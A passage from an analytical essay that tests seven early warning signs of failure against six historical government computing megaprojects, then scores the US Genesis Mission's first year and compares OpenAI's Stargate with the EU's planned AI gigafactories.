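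| Expert departure | Absent: foreign specialists came to help, 1983 | Present: Kahn left, September 1985 | Present: open letter, July 2014 | Absent: most researchers stayed, 1976 to 1980 | Absent: no known departures by 1953 | Absent: over 800 researchers, September 2017 |
| No committed user | Present: manufacturers refused to share the cost, 1982 | Absent: navy using a planning system, 1986 | Disputed: joint funding scheme in 2013, but few commitments by 2015 | Absent: companies paying over half, from 1976 | Absent: Air Force paying, from 1950 | Absent: two agencies paying for their own needs, 2016 |
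| Replaced target | Disputed: short-term aims narrowed, 1984 | Absent: still aiming at machine intelligence, 1987 | Present: whole brain by 2023 dropped, 2015 | Absent: same goal, 1977 | Present: flight simulator became air defence, March 1950 | Absent: Aurora's target raised, 2017 |
| Overtaken hardware | Absent: first machine only 19 months old, 1985 | Absent: parallel machines just entering use, 1987 | Absent: rivals caught up only after 2020 | Absent: no special-purpose computer, 1977 | Absent: no commercial rival to Whirlwind, 1953 | Absent: nearly standard commercial chips, 2018 |
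| Slipped milestone | Absent: first machine on time, December 1983 | Absent: demonstrations passed, May 1985 to June 1986 | Absent: platforms opened on time, March 2016 | Absent: no published deadline missed by 1977 | Absent: no schedule until January 1954 | Present: Aurora's 2018 machine cancelled, late 2017 |

### Missed warnings, false alarms and odds

A likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change an outsider's mind. It is the share of failures that show the sign, divided by the share of successes that do. With only three projects in each group, the raw shares are too extreme, because a sign missing from three successes could easily turn up in a fourth. A standard correction is to estimate each share as (k+1)/(n+2), where k is the number of projects with the sign and n is the number in the group.

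For a theory gap, this gives 4/5 for the failures and 2/5 for the successes, a ratio of 2. Someone who thought a project equally likely to fail or succeed would put its chance of failure at 67 percent after finding a theory gap. The next table shows the same calculation for every sign. Where it gives two figures, the first counts disputed scores as present and the second as absent.

| Sign | Missed warnings | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure, starting from 50% |
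| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| No independent review | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 2 or 3 | 67% or 75% |
| Expert departure | 1 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| No committed user | 1 or 2 | 0 | 3 or 2 | 75% or 67% |
| Replaced target | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1.5 or 1 | 60% or 50% |
| Overtaken hardware | 3 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Slipped milestone | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |

A theory gap has a lower ratio than expert departure, but it was present in every failure, so its absence is more reassuring. On these figures, a project without a theory gap has a 25 percent chance of failure, compared with 33 percent for a project that has kept its experts.

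This sign's score depends heavily on SAGE. Core memory was working more than two months before SAGE's cutoff, so if the sign counted only gaps still open on that date, it would separate the six projects perfectly. The ratio would rise to 4 and the chance of failure to 80 percent. SAGE's engineers could also specify exactly what the missing memory had to do, whereas nobody could specify common sense or a correct simulation of a brain. That difference probably matters, but redefining a sign to fit six known outcomes gives no evidence of how well it would predict the outcome of another project.

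The sign **No independent review** misclassifies one project however the disputed scores are counted. Marking the Human Brain Project as disputed too, because the European Commission still signed its funding agreements, would fix the ratio at 2. The two Japanese projects are a reason for caution, because MITI supervised both in much the same way and only one reached its goal.

**Expert departure** gave no false alarms, but Kahn's exit from DARPA is a weak example because managers there seldom stay long. Without that example, the ratio falls to 2. The sign missed the Fifth Generation because specialists in common sense had never joined ICOT.

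**No committed user** is a weaker sign than one might expect, because Strategic Computing had the backing of the navy and the air force and still missed its goal. The sign worked better for the program's separate applications. The army had shown little interest in DARPA's land vehicle, which DARPA cancelled. When DARPA started a new program for unmanned ground vehicles in the early 1990s, Roland and Shiman report, the army shared the funding.

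DARPA's stealth aircraft program of the 1970s is another example. According to Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (2019), the agency's director, George Heilmeier, insisted on Air Force backing before building a prototype. The Air Force doubted that the aircraft would be useful and agreed on condition that the money did not come from its existing programs, so it is unclear how much it risked. The prototype led to the F-117A. Cheney and Van Atta warn that DARPA's well-known programs may differ from its less visible ones, so a famous success like this is a poor test of the sign.

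Sigma, MITI's unsuccessful software project, is a slightly better test because it is not one of the six. It had no committed users and no obvious theory gap. Adding it as a fourth failure raises the ratio for lacking committed users to between 2.5 and 3.3 and lowers the ratio for a theory gap to 1.7. Without Sigma, both ratios could be 2, so one extra project is enough to make the ratio for lacking committed users clearly higher.

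The **replaced target** sign is almost useless on these scores. It gave a false alarm for SAGE, where the computer survived because it was given a new purpose, and it appeared too late in Strategic Computing to serve as a warning.

**Overtaken hardware** never appeared early enough to warn of a failure, mostly because the special machines were too new to have two sets of benchmarks. It did appear early in MITI's Superspeed Computer project, but that machine still reached its target speed.

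**Slipped milestone** has a ratio below 1, which taken literally would make a missed deadline a sign of success. This result comes entirely from Aurora, which began under an earlier purchasing program. If Aurora's delay does not count, no project shows the sign and the ratio is 1.

Early milestones are uninformative because the hardest work comes later and managers usually choose early targets they expect to meet. They will also divert effort from harder problems to meet those targets, as Martin Marietta did with DARPA's land vehicle. SAGE, by contrast, scores well because it had published no dates to miss.

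### How much could be luck

If a sign appeared in three of the six projects at random, it would match the three failures exactly 1 time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three projects from six. With seven independent signs of this kind, the chance that at least one matches them is 1 − (19/20)⁷, or about 30 percent. A single exact match would therefore be weak evidence, and none of the seven signs matched exactly.

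Four of the six projects had a theory gap, including all three failures. Four projects picked at random would include all three failures 1 time in 5 (3 of 15 possible combinations). Experts left two projects, both of which failed, and the chance of picking two failures at random is also 1 in 5. The odds are the same for a lack of independent review, and for the lack of a committed user if the disputed score counts as present.

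The four signs are far from independent, so together they are weaker evidence than they look. Each had a 1 in 5 chance of doing this well by luck, and all four would do so only once in 625 times if they were independent. But the neuroscientists who protested against the Human Brain Project objected to both its science and its management, so one quarrel contributed to three signs. Multiplying the ratios for a theory gap and expert departure would give 6, and an 86 percent chance of failure, partly by counting the same objections twice. Hindsight also shaped the list of signs and the scoring of doubtful cases.

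With the correction used here, three failures and three successes cannot produce a ratio above 4. The 50 percent starting chance of failure is also an assumption. A ratio of 2 raises the chance of failure from 20 to 33 percent if one project in five fails, and from 80 to 89 percent if four in five fail.

MITI's record suggests that more than half of such projects may fail. MIT Technology Review says that of the high-technology projects in Scott Callon's book, the VLSI project is arguably the only one that was even a partial success. That judgement is based on more than whether projects met their stated goals, since the book also covers the Superspeed Computer, which exceeded its target speed. It also shows how much choosing VLSI as a case biases the comparison towards success.

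### What thousands of IT projects can add

Researchers have much more data on ordinary IT projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from companies and half from US government agencies, through freedom-of-information requests. The researchers could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them.

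The median ratio of actual cost to budget was 1.0, and overruns were about as common as underruns. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects went enormously over budget. One small software job, budgeted at $1,500, cost $425,000.

Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, overruns followed a power law, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. The fitted curve implies that 41 percent of these projects cost more than four times their estimate, 12 percent more than ten times and 5 percent more than 20 times. Costs above ten times the estimate were even more common than the curve predicts.

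Other samples show a similar pattern:

- Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found an average overrun of 27 percent in 1,471 projects. One project in six overran by 200 percent on average, which means the others must have finished about 8 percent under budget on average.
- Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical public-sector project met its budget but took 24 percent longer than planned. Costs exceeded the budget by more than a quarter in 18 percent of projects.
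- *Double Whammy* (2013) cites an organisation with 867 projects in which the median project came in 38 percent under budget, while the average overrun was 286 percent.

Because of this heavy tail, an estimate of the risk from a small sample can be badly wrong. A sample of six projects will probably include no disasters if the projects are ordinary, but may include several if they are famous.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that dependencies between components cause the extreme overruns. They simulated a project with 300 components, about half of which depended on nothing else. One component affected 75 others and another affected 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one component chosen at random went over budget, and the overrun spread to everything connected to it. The totals had a heavy tail much like the one in the real data.

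The simulation shows that a chain reaction could produce such a tail, but it doesn't show that this happened in real projects. The researchers chose the pattern of connections and allowed a single component to overrun by as much as the worst project in their data. Still, the result is a reason to take theory gaps seriously. If one component can stop everything that depends on it, an outsider should check whether that component exists before checking whether the average task is on time.

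These studies can't test the seven signs directly, mainly because a cost overrun doesn't show whether a project met its goals. The cost estimate for SAGE nearly doubled, but the network worked. The James Webb Space Telescope also works, though it went 450 percent over budget, according to strategy+business. The Human Brain Project failed after spending about 40 percent less than its headline budget.

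Flyvbjerg and colleagues have no data on when each overrun began, and they left out cancelled projects. The average estimate in their sample was $6.6 million, and four of the six megaprojects cost more than the largest, which was $593.5 million. One earlier study they list looked for early warnings of overruns in the wording of business cases, but it covered only six Dutch government projects, no more than this comparison does.

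It is also unclear how to extend the results to longer projects. The 2022 study found no significant difference in overruns between short and long projects, but Budzier and Flyvbjerg had earlier found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. If that trend continued, a ten-year project would carry about 38 percentage points more risk than a one-year project.

The data are most useful as a minimum. In *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025), Flyvbjerg recalls a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations, which had almost no precedent. The official proposed using the cost risk of roads, bridges and tunnels as a minimum and assuming the real risk was higher. The same reasoning works for megaprojects, which have all the problems of ordinary IT and often also need new science.

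Planners tend to resist such comparisons. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) argues that the tendency to see one's own project as one of a kind leads to poor performance. But types of project do differ. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 types and finds that cost risk has the heaviest tail in IT. It considers ambiguous goals, which resemble a theory gap, as one possible explanation, but its data neither prove nor rule this out.

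### The failures aimed higher

All three failures tried to reproduce some part of human intelligence or the brain, and none of the successes did. From these six cases alone, nobody can tell whether a theory gap predicts failure or whether projects of this kind fail regardless.

The size of the technical leap does not seem to have caused the failures. The Fifth Generation needed a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in reasoning speed and largely achieved it, while the exascale program needed only a 50-fold improvement. Sigma failed despite its modest aims. The Apollo program was as ambitious as any of the six computing projects and succeeded. McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* that Apollo had a fairly precise plan from start to finish and did not depend on new scientific discoveries.

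Some evidence also suggests that governments can sponsor basic research well. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* measured how many patents companies produced before, during and after joining a large number of Japanese government-sponsored consortia. The consortia worked best when they focused on basic research. But patents are by-products, so this does not show that such consortia reach their stated goals.

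A proper test would compare ambitious projects that have a complete plan with modest ones that depend on something nobody can specify. The ambitious projects should fail more often if ambition is the problem, and the modest ones should if the problem is a gap in theory.

### The time was not ripe

Expert systems illustrate Gwern's view that the technology, not the management, held back Strategic Computing. MYCIN, an early expert system for medical diagnosis, took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules, which would have taken more than 1,200 person-years at MYCIN's rate. Faster computers would not have helped people write rules faster, and when those computers arrived, expert systems could not make much use of them. Neural networks could later use the extra computing power, and Gwern credits them with solving the vision problems that DARPA's land vehicle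 project had failed to solve.

Comparing the Fifth Generation with Strategic Computing supports this view. The projects ran in the same decade but were organised very differently. Japan used a central laboratory and had no committed users, while DARPA spread the work over dozens of contractors and had two armed services as customers. Neither project produced machine intelligence, which suggests that users and management made little difference to the main goal, although they clearly affected the by-products.

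If bad timing is the real cause of failure, a theory gap is still a valid early sign, because it is how bad timing appears to outsiders. Independent review would then be useful mainly for stopping a project sooner. But people can explain any failure afterward by saying the field was "not ripe", so outsiders need a measure they can check beforehand, such as whether results on a fixed test improve as researchers add computing power. Speech recognition was improving in this way in the mid-1980s, but general vision was not.

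Later attempts at the same goal can also help distinguish bad timing from bad management. If they succeed despite equally poor review and equally uncommitted users, timing was probably the main cause of the earlier failure. If only the better-managed attempts succeed, the management signs deserve more weight.

### Politics rewards impossible promises

Governments may also choose the projects that promise the most, which are the least likely to deliver. Roland and Shiman, as quoted by Gwern, write of Strategic Computing that "an elaborate structure was created to sell the program" and that daily work bore little resemblance to the plan. When they asked former DARPA staff to name one document from the program that could be taken at face value, the staff could not think of any. This is a reason to look for early signs in evidence that a project's managers did not write, rather than in official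 papers.

DARPA promised more when Cooper had Kahn's proposal rebuilt around applications with deadlines and Kelly set targets that researchers thought were too hard, but neither change made the technology more likely to work.

Politics can't be the whole explanation. The graphene project, which studied a material that already existed, had the same incentive to exaggerate as the Human Brain Project but caused little controversy. Exaggeration probably does the most harm when nobody knows enough to check it, so politics and the gap in theory are probably parts of the same problem.

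Researchers could test whether politics selects for impossible promises by comparing winning proposals with losing ones, such as those from the four losing finalists in the European competition. Independent experts could judge how achievable each proposal was without knowing which ones had won. If politics does favor impossible promises, the winners should look less achievable. Private estimates that engineers made before a project was funded would also help show whether the planners had believed their own targets.

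Even a good study would need many more cases. Suppose a theory gap appears in 80 percent of failures and 40 percent of successes, as estimated from these six projects. A researcher would then need about 23 failures and 23 successes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That many state-backed computing megaprojects with clear goals and known outcomes may be hard to find, so the study would probably have to include large projects from other fields.

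## The Genesis Mission, one year in

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 through *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which put the US Department of Energy in charge. The department has to build a shared platform for AI-assisted research, and the mission's headline goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The first third of that decade, counted from the order, ends in late March 2029. After one year, the mission has had little time to show early signs. But nobody knows how it will end, so hindsight cannot distort its scores, as it may have for the six older projects.

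### The platform and its machines

The platform will connect the department's supercomputers, AI models, datasets and robotic laboratories. A chemist looking for a better battery material could ask a model for candidates, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best few to a robotic laboratory. The measurements would go back to the model, which would suggest the next batch. All these parts already exist in some form. The department hopes to save the time that researchers now spend getting access to each one and moving data between them.

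The new machines use commercial AI chips. NVIDIA and the department are installing Equinox, with 10,000 graphics processors, at Argonne National Laboratory, and plan a second machine, Solstice, with 100,000. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* puts Solstice at 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaflops per processor. Frontier, the department's first exascale machine, reaches about 0.03 petaflops per processor on LINPACK. These figures almost certainly measure different things, because AI programs can use much less precise numbers than LINPACK does, and chips process less precise numbers far faster.

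In February 2026 the department chose 26 challenges for the mission, ranging from fusion power to digitising old nuclear records. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that this was too many. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. IFP also thought that building a platform for all scientists was a different job from solving the department's own problems, and that officials should decide which came first.

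The government instead broadened the mission. In July more than 15 agencies joined, and the new list of challenges included childhood cancer, veterans' health and data from space telescopes. The department has also promised a fault-tolerant quantum computer (one that corrects its own errors) by 2028. Many in the industry expect practical machines of this kind later this decade or early in the next (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

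### Seven deadlines

The executive order set seven deadlines for the first year. Early in 2026 Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, said that teams were on track to meet them, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). Outsiders can check whether only some of the deadlines were met, because the order required officials to finish each task but not to publish the result.

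The Department of Energy published its 26 challenges on 12 February (Zhang, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026). Department slides dated 27 March list Argonne and Oak Ridge among the laboratories that will supply the platform's computing (Department of Energy, 2026). The longer list of challenges came out on 22 July with the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The same day, the department demonstrated the platform at a summit in Washington (FedScoop, *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, 2026).

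| Due in 2026 | Task | Result | On whose word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 January | Send the White House at least 20 challenges | Unclear; 26 published on 12 February | Zhang |
| 22 February | Identify available computing resources | Unconfirmed; partner laboratories listed by late March | Department of Energy slides |
| 22 February, if the first list was on time | Expand the list with other agencies | Five months late, on 22 July | White House |
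| 24 March | Identify initial data and models, and plan how to add more | Unconfirmed | Gil's general assurance only |
| 22 July | Review robotic laboratories | Unconfirmed | Gil's general assurance only |
| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Video shown on 22 July | FedScoop |
| 24 November | Report to the president | Unconfirmed | Nobody's |

The clearest delay is in the expanded list. IFP wrote around the start of July that officials were still considering challenges linked to NASA and other agencies, so it seems unlikely that they finished the list in February and kept it private until the summit.

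The demonstration came a month early, but it was a pre-recorded video that played after "several delays and false starts", and some in the audience felt let down. It showed how a researcher could log in once, choose an AI model and start work without waiting for a purchase to go through. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said the single login had been both a technical and an administrative problem, so this was real progress. Still, a video does not show whether the system works reliably, and the director of another laboratory, Savannah River, talked of using the platform "as it emerges". The department can fairly claim to have met the deadline, partly because the order only told it to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, which even a failed attempt would have satisfied.

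### What would count as a doubling

The executive order does not include the doubling goal, and officials have worded it in several ways. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) gives it as doubling the productivity and impact of American "science and engineering investments". Two months later, Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) gave the last phrase as "research and innovation". The White House announcement in July aimed to double "R&D output", which is a different goal because output can double without any gain in productivity if research spending also doubles.

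None of these versions includes a unit of measurement or a starting figure. The White House order comes closest to an official metric by requiring the annual report to cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". The program could easily do well on one of these and poorly on another.

Suppose a team takes four years to design a reactor part and publishes two papers a year while it works. AI could speed up either the design or the writing:

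| Case | Time to finish the design | Papers per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 4 years | 2 |
| AI speeds up the design | 2 years | 2 |
| AI speeds up the writing | 4 years | 4 |

The team's productivity doubles only when AI speeds up the writing if the department counts papers, and only when AI speeds up the design if it measures the time to a result. Faster writing doesn't deliver the reactor part any sooner. The government could therefore announce success or failure from the same laboratory by choosing the metric afterwards. Paper counts are an especially poor choice now that AI makes papers easier to write. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, listed a Financial Times article on concerns that the volume of research was soaring while its quality fell.

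Some individual challenges have better targets. IFP lists several, including at least halving the time it takes to deliver a nuclear reactor, cutting reactors' operating costs by more than 50 percent, and making electricity grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. An outsider could check these if the department first measured how long the work takes today, as the exascale program did with its main applications.

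Even a large speed-up in one step can shorten a project only slightly. If licensing and construction take five years of a ten-year reactor project and AI cannot shorten them, the project would take five years even if design took no time. The department also plans to use AI for licensing and construction in its nuclear project, but regulators and builders will have to accept its use.

Doubling productivity in ten years requires steady growth of about 7 percent a year. At that rate, productivity would be about 26 percent higher by March 2029, a third of the way through the period. Checking for that increase would be a useful early test, but only if somebody sets the metric and the baseline well before then.

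### Awards, credits and pledges

The department announced $320 million in awards in December 2025, mostly to its own laboratories for AI models and the platform. In March 2026 it offered another $293 million to teams working on the challenges. Thousands applied, which the department called the largest response to a funding opportunity in its history.

In July the Genesis Mission chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The awards total about $250 million. One nuclear energy project gets $60 million over three years, which leaves the others an average of less than $700,000 each. Most of these are small trials whose teams can apply for more money later.

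The larger awards came in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects that share $159 million, or about $13 million each. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion device. The department also added six smaller projects and put the first-year total at 297. Together, the July and October awards exceed the $293 million offered in March by more than $100 million, perhaps because some cover several years.

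Companies have offered much more, mainly in AI tools and computing credits rather than cash. In October, 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in this form (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, so these three suppliers account for 71 percent of the total. By late November, the total for all industry partners was $2.5 billion.

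A dollar of credit is worth less to the mission than a dollar of cash because it can buy only the supplier's own products. Its face value may also be well above what it costs the supplier to provide those products, and researchers may leave some credits unused. Of Microsoft's $60 million pledge, for example, $40 million is credits for researchers over three years and $20 million is engineering and other support.

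| Money | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Energy awards | About $729 million | Announced; some payments spread over several years |
| Commitments by federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Promised, partly from future budgets |
| Contributions from companies | $2.5 billion | Pledged, largely as credits and services |
| Request for a new AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |

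These rows may overlap, since the $5 billion could include some of the department's own awards. None of the rows shows how much the government has spent. When the department chose the July projects, it warned that selection did not commit it to provide funding and that it could still cancel negotiations.

The next year's budget is more uncertain. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a draft Senate bill would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Until Congress agrees on a final figure, the department is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its full ambition unless Congress adopted it as its own.

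### Where the research money comes from

Scientists have worried since the start that the mission would take money from other research. Cho, a reporter for the journal Science, described fears that the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which spends $8.2 billion a year, would shrink as new offices for AI and fusion grew.

In an interview published on 20 November, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

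The budget figures support the critics up to a point. IFP found that most of the money for the December awards and the March offer came from the department's regular budget, including funds for Office of Science work already under way. A 2025 tax and spending law provided only $265 million in new money for AI. Even if all of that went to Genesis, the department had to find about $350 million elsewhere.

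Some of this is relabelling rather than diversion. IFP notes that the challenges draw largely on existing projects at the national laboratories, and paying for those projects under a new name takes nothing from them. But new awards from the same budget leave less for other grants unless Congress increases the total. Relabelling also makes it harder to judge the mission, which may get credit for results the laboratories would have produced anyway.

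The administration's plans for 2027 make the concern more serious. Its budget request would eliminate most research on atmospheric and environmental systems and cut the related modelling by 76 percent, according to AIP, and the remaining modelling would focus on AI and Genesis. The request would cut the department's computing research by only 1 percent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also told the committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

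Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of federal research, not a substitute for the rest. The choice of metric matters here too, because output per dollar can rise while the country produces less science. If research spending fell by a fifth and output by a tenth, output per dollar would rise by 12.5 percent.

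### Scoring the seven signs

The table gives each sign's score in early December 2026 and the next evidence that could settle or change it.

| Sign | Score | Next evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slipped milestone | Present: expanded list five months late | None needed |
| Replaced target | Absent | Budget request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027, and the next yearly update of the challenges |
| Theory gap | Not yet observable | The first annual report, if it is published and sets a metric |
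| Overtaken hardware | Absent | Benchmarks for Solstice and commercial machines, once it opens |
| No independent review | Present | The 2027 spending law, if Congress orders an outside review |
| Expert departure | Absent | Applications for larger awards, due on 17 December 2026 |
| No committed user | Absent | The 2027 spending law, and user numbers in the annual report |

The theory gap is the hardest sign to score. AI has already helped with some kinds of science; AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize. If doubling means publishing twice as many papers, the mission does not depend on any new invention. If it means making twice as many important discoveries in every field, nobody has shown that a shared platform can produce them, and IFP warns that some fields still lack the necessary data or instruments. A strict judge might mark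 the sign as already present because nobody has specified the goal. The department could fix that by choosing a metric, whereas DARPA had no such easy remedy. The promised quantum computer is closer to a true theory gap, but the doubling goal does not depend on it.

The lack of independent review is easier to judge. The department runs the mission, chooses the projects and writes the annual report, which goes to the president through the White House office that leads the mission. The order gives no outside body a role in judging the results. Congress has held hearings and refused the $1.2 billion, but budget control did not count as independent review for Strategic Computing either. IFP wants Congress to demand progress reports against measurable outcomes. That would be a start, but the department would still write the reports.

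The companies' pledges should not count as evidence of committed users, because NVIDIA and AMD are suppliers. Many firms likewise joined Sigma, MITI's failed software project, to supply tools rather than to use them. Other agencies' promises are better evidence, though these agencies may be paying mainly for their own research. In July the Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $200 million from its 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from the next one. The White House order requires the annual report to describe how people are using the platform, and a count of regular users would be more informative than the count of institutions taking part in the July projects, which was 342.

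Experts are not leaving the mission, but the record number of applications is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because scientists who are losing other grants have a strong reason to apply. Thousands of researchers protested in 2026 against a proposed rule that would let political appointees choose which research proposals to fund. They were objecting to a government-wide policy, not to Genesis, so the protest is not a warning sign about the mission.

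The warning sign of a replaced target is also absent, because officials have added goals without withdrawing the original one. Changing "productivity" to "output" would count as replacing the target if the change became permanent, but the Department of Energy was still promising to double "scientific productivity" on the day the White House used the new wording.

The hardware is unlikely to fall behind commercial machines because it uses the same chips. The department's software is more likely to fall behind. IFP points out that companies already lead in developing AI models for science and have far more computing power, so they may release better models before the department finishes its own.

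## Stargate and Europe's AI gigafactories

AI companies have far more computing power than the laboratories behind the Genesis Mission, and Stargate is the best-known effort to expand it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. Its main partners were the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud-computing company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi-backed investor MGX. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States.

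The European Union opened a call for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. These are large data centres that groups of companies will build and run, while public bodies promise to buy some of the computing time.

The table gives chip counts in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, so a single newer chip counts as two or more.

| | Stargate | EU gigafactories |
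| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised spending | $500 billion by January 2029 | About €30 billion, up to €10 billion of it public |
| Promised power | 10 gigawatts (GW) | At least 930 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment |
| Chips | About 9.7 million H100-equivalents projected at three sites by late 2028 | At least 600,000 H100-equivalents |
| Contracted by late 2026 | Several sites leased or under construction | No sites; 18 countries have agreed to buy computing time jointly |
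| Running by late 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents, using 824 MW | Nothing |

### What governments contribute

The Stargate announcement included no federal money for construction. President Trump publicly supported the plan and promised to use emergency powers to get power plants built quickly. The original venture did include some state-backed money, but it came from Abu Dhabi through MGX.

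American governments mainly contribute permission to build, and much of that comes from the states. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas approved a 2,582 MW gas plant for Stargate's campus in Shackelford County on 19 November 2026. An earlier permit, for 709 MW, had covered less than half of what the campus needs. A state can also withdraw this support. Texas had just ended a two-month pause in approving such plants, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised during the campaign to pause all data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards.

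The EU contributes as a customer. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, set the terms in its *Tender Specifications* (2026).

| | Medium site | Large site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| First phase: minimum H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| First phase: EU purchases per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Second phase: minimum H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
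| Second phase: minimum power for computing equipment | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Second phase: further EU purchases per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Participating countries must at least match the EU's purchases. Payments start only after a site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and they continue for five years. The companies must therefore finance construction themselves, and taxpayers pay nothing for a site that never opens.

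The EU's purchases also can't exceed 17 percent of what a site spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €5 billion of EU money, the seven sites would have to spend about €29 billion on equipment alone. EuroHPC JU expects each site to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion in total. A large site that cost €5 billion could sell the EU at most €850 million of computing time, even if the whole budget went to equipment. The sites may therefore receive less than the full €5 billion.

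On the day the call opened, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only €1 billion of EU money is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

### One working site in Texas

Stargate's first site is in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe started construction on the first two buildings in September 2024, four months before the White House announcement, and had them running a year later. Cleanview's June 2026 newsletter analysis, *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, calls this the fastest construction Cleanview has measured.

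Outsiders can follow the later work in satellite images. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains the method. AI chips give off so much heat that a data centre needs huge chillers, which are visible in the images. Epoch AI combines the images with permits and hardware specifications to estimate how much power the chips can use, and from that how many chips there are.

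Satellite images probably show whether a building can be cooled better than they show whether its chips are switched on. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counted four of Abilene's eight buildings as operational. Epoch AI then cut its count to two because a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

Abilene has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI now estimates that the site has 824 MW of power for its chips, computing performance equal to 1.02 million H100s, and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. At about 100 MW per building, that implies all eight buildings are running. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Two other American AI data centres are larger, including one that Amazon built for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so White House backing was not essential for building on this scale.

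Nothing was running at the Shackelford County campus in July 2026, though Epoch AI projected 3.6 million H100-equivalents there at a cost of $53 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects another 5.1 million at a third site. Both sites should reach these totals in late 2028, weeks before Stargate's four years end.

About half of those four years had passed by December 2026. Abilene accounts for 6 percent of the promised $500 billion. Counting cooling and other equipment, it uses about 1.2 GW, or 12 percent of the promised 10 GW. These shares understate progress, because the companies have also spent money on unfinished sites. But the companies have to deliver most of the capacity in the last year, which leaves little time to recover from a delay.

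Europe's seven sites would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents after their second phase, about 60 percent of what Abilene already has. They would probably have more, because at Abilene's efficiency the 120 MW required at a medium site could run about 148,000 H100-equivalents, twice the minimum for such a site.

Even so, no single gigafactory is likely to train one of the world's largest models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 25 times the minimum for a large gigafactory. The sites could still train smaller models, adapt existing ones and run them for European users.

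### Scaling laws and the theory gap

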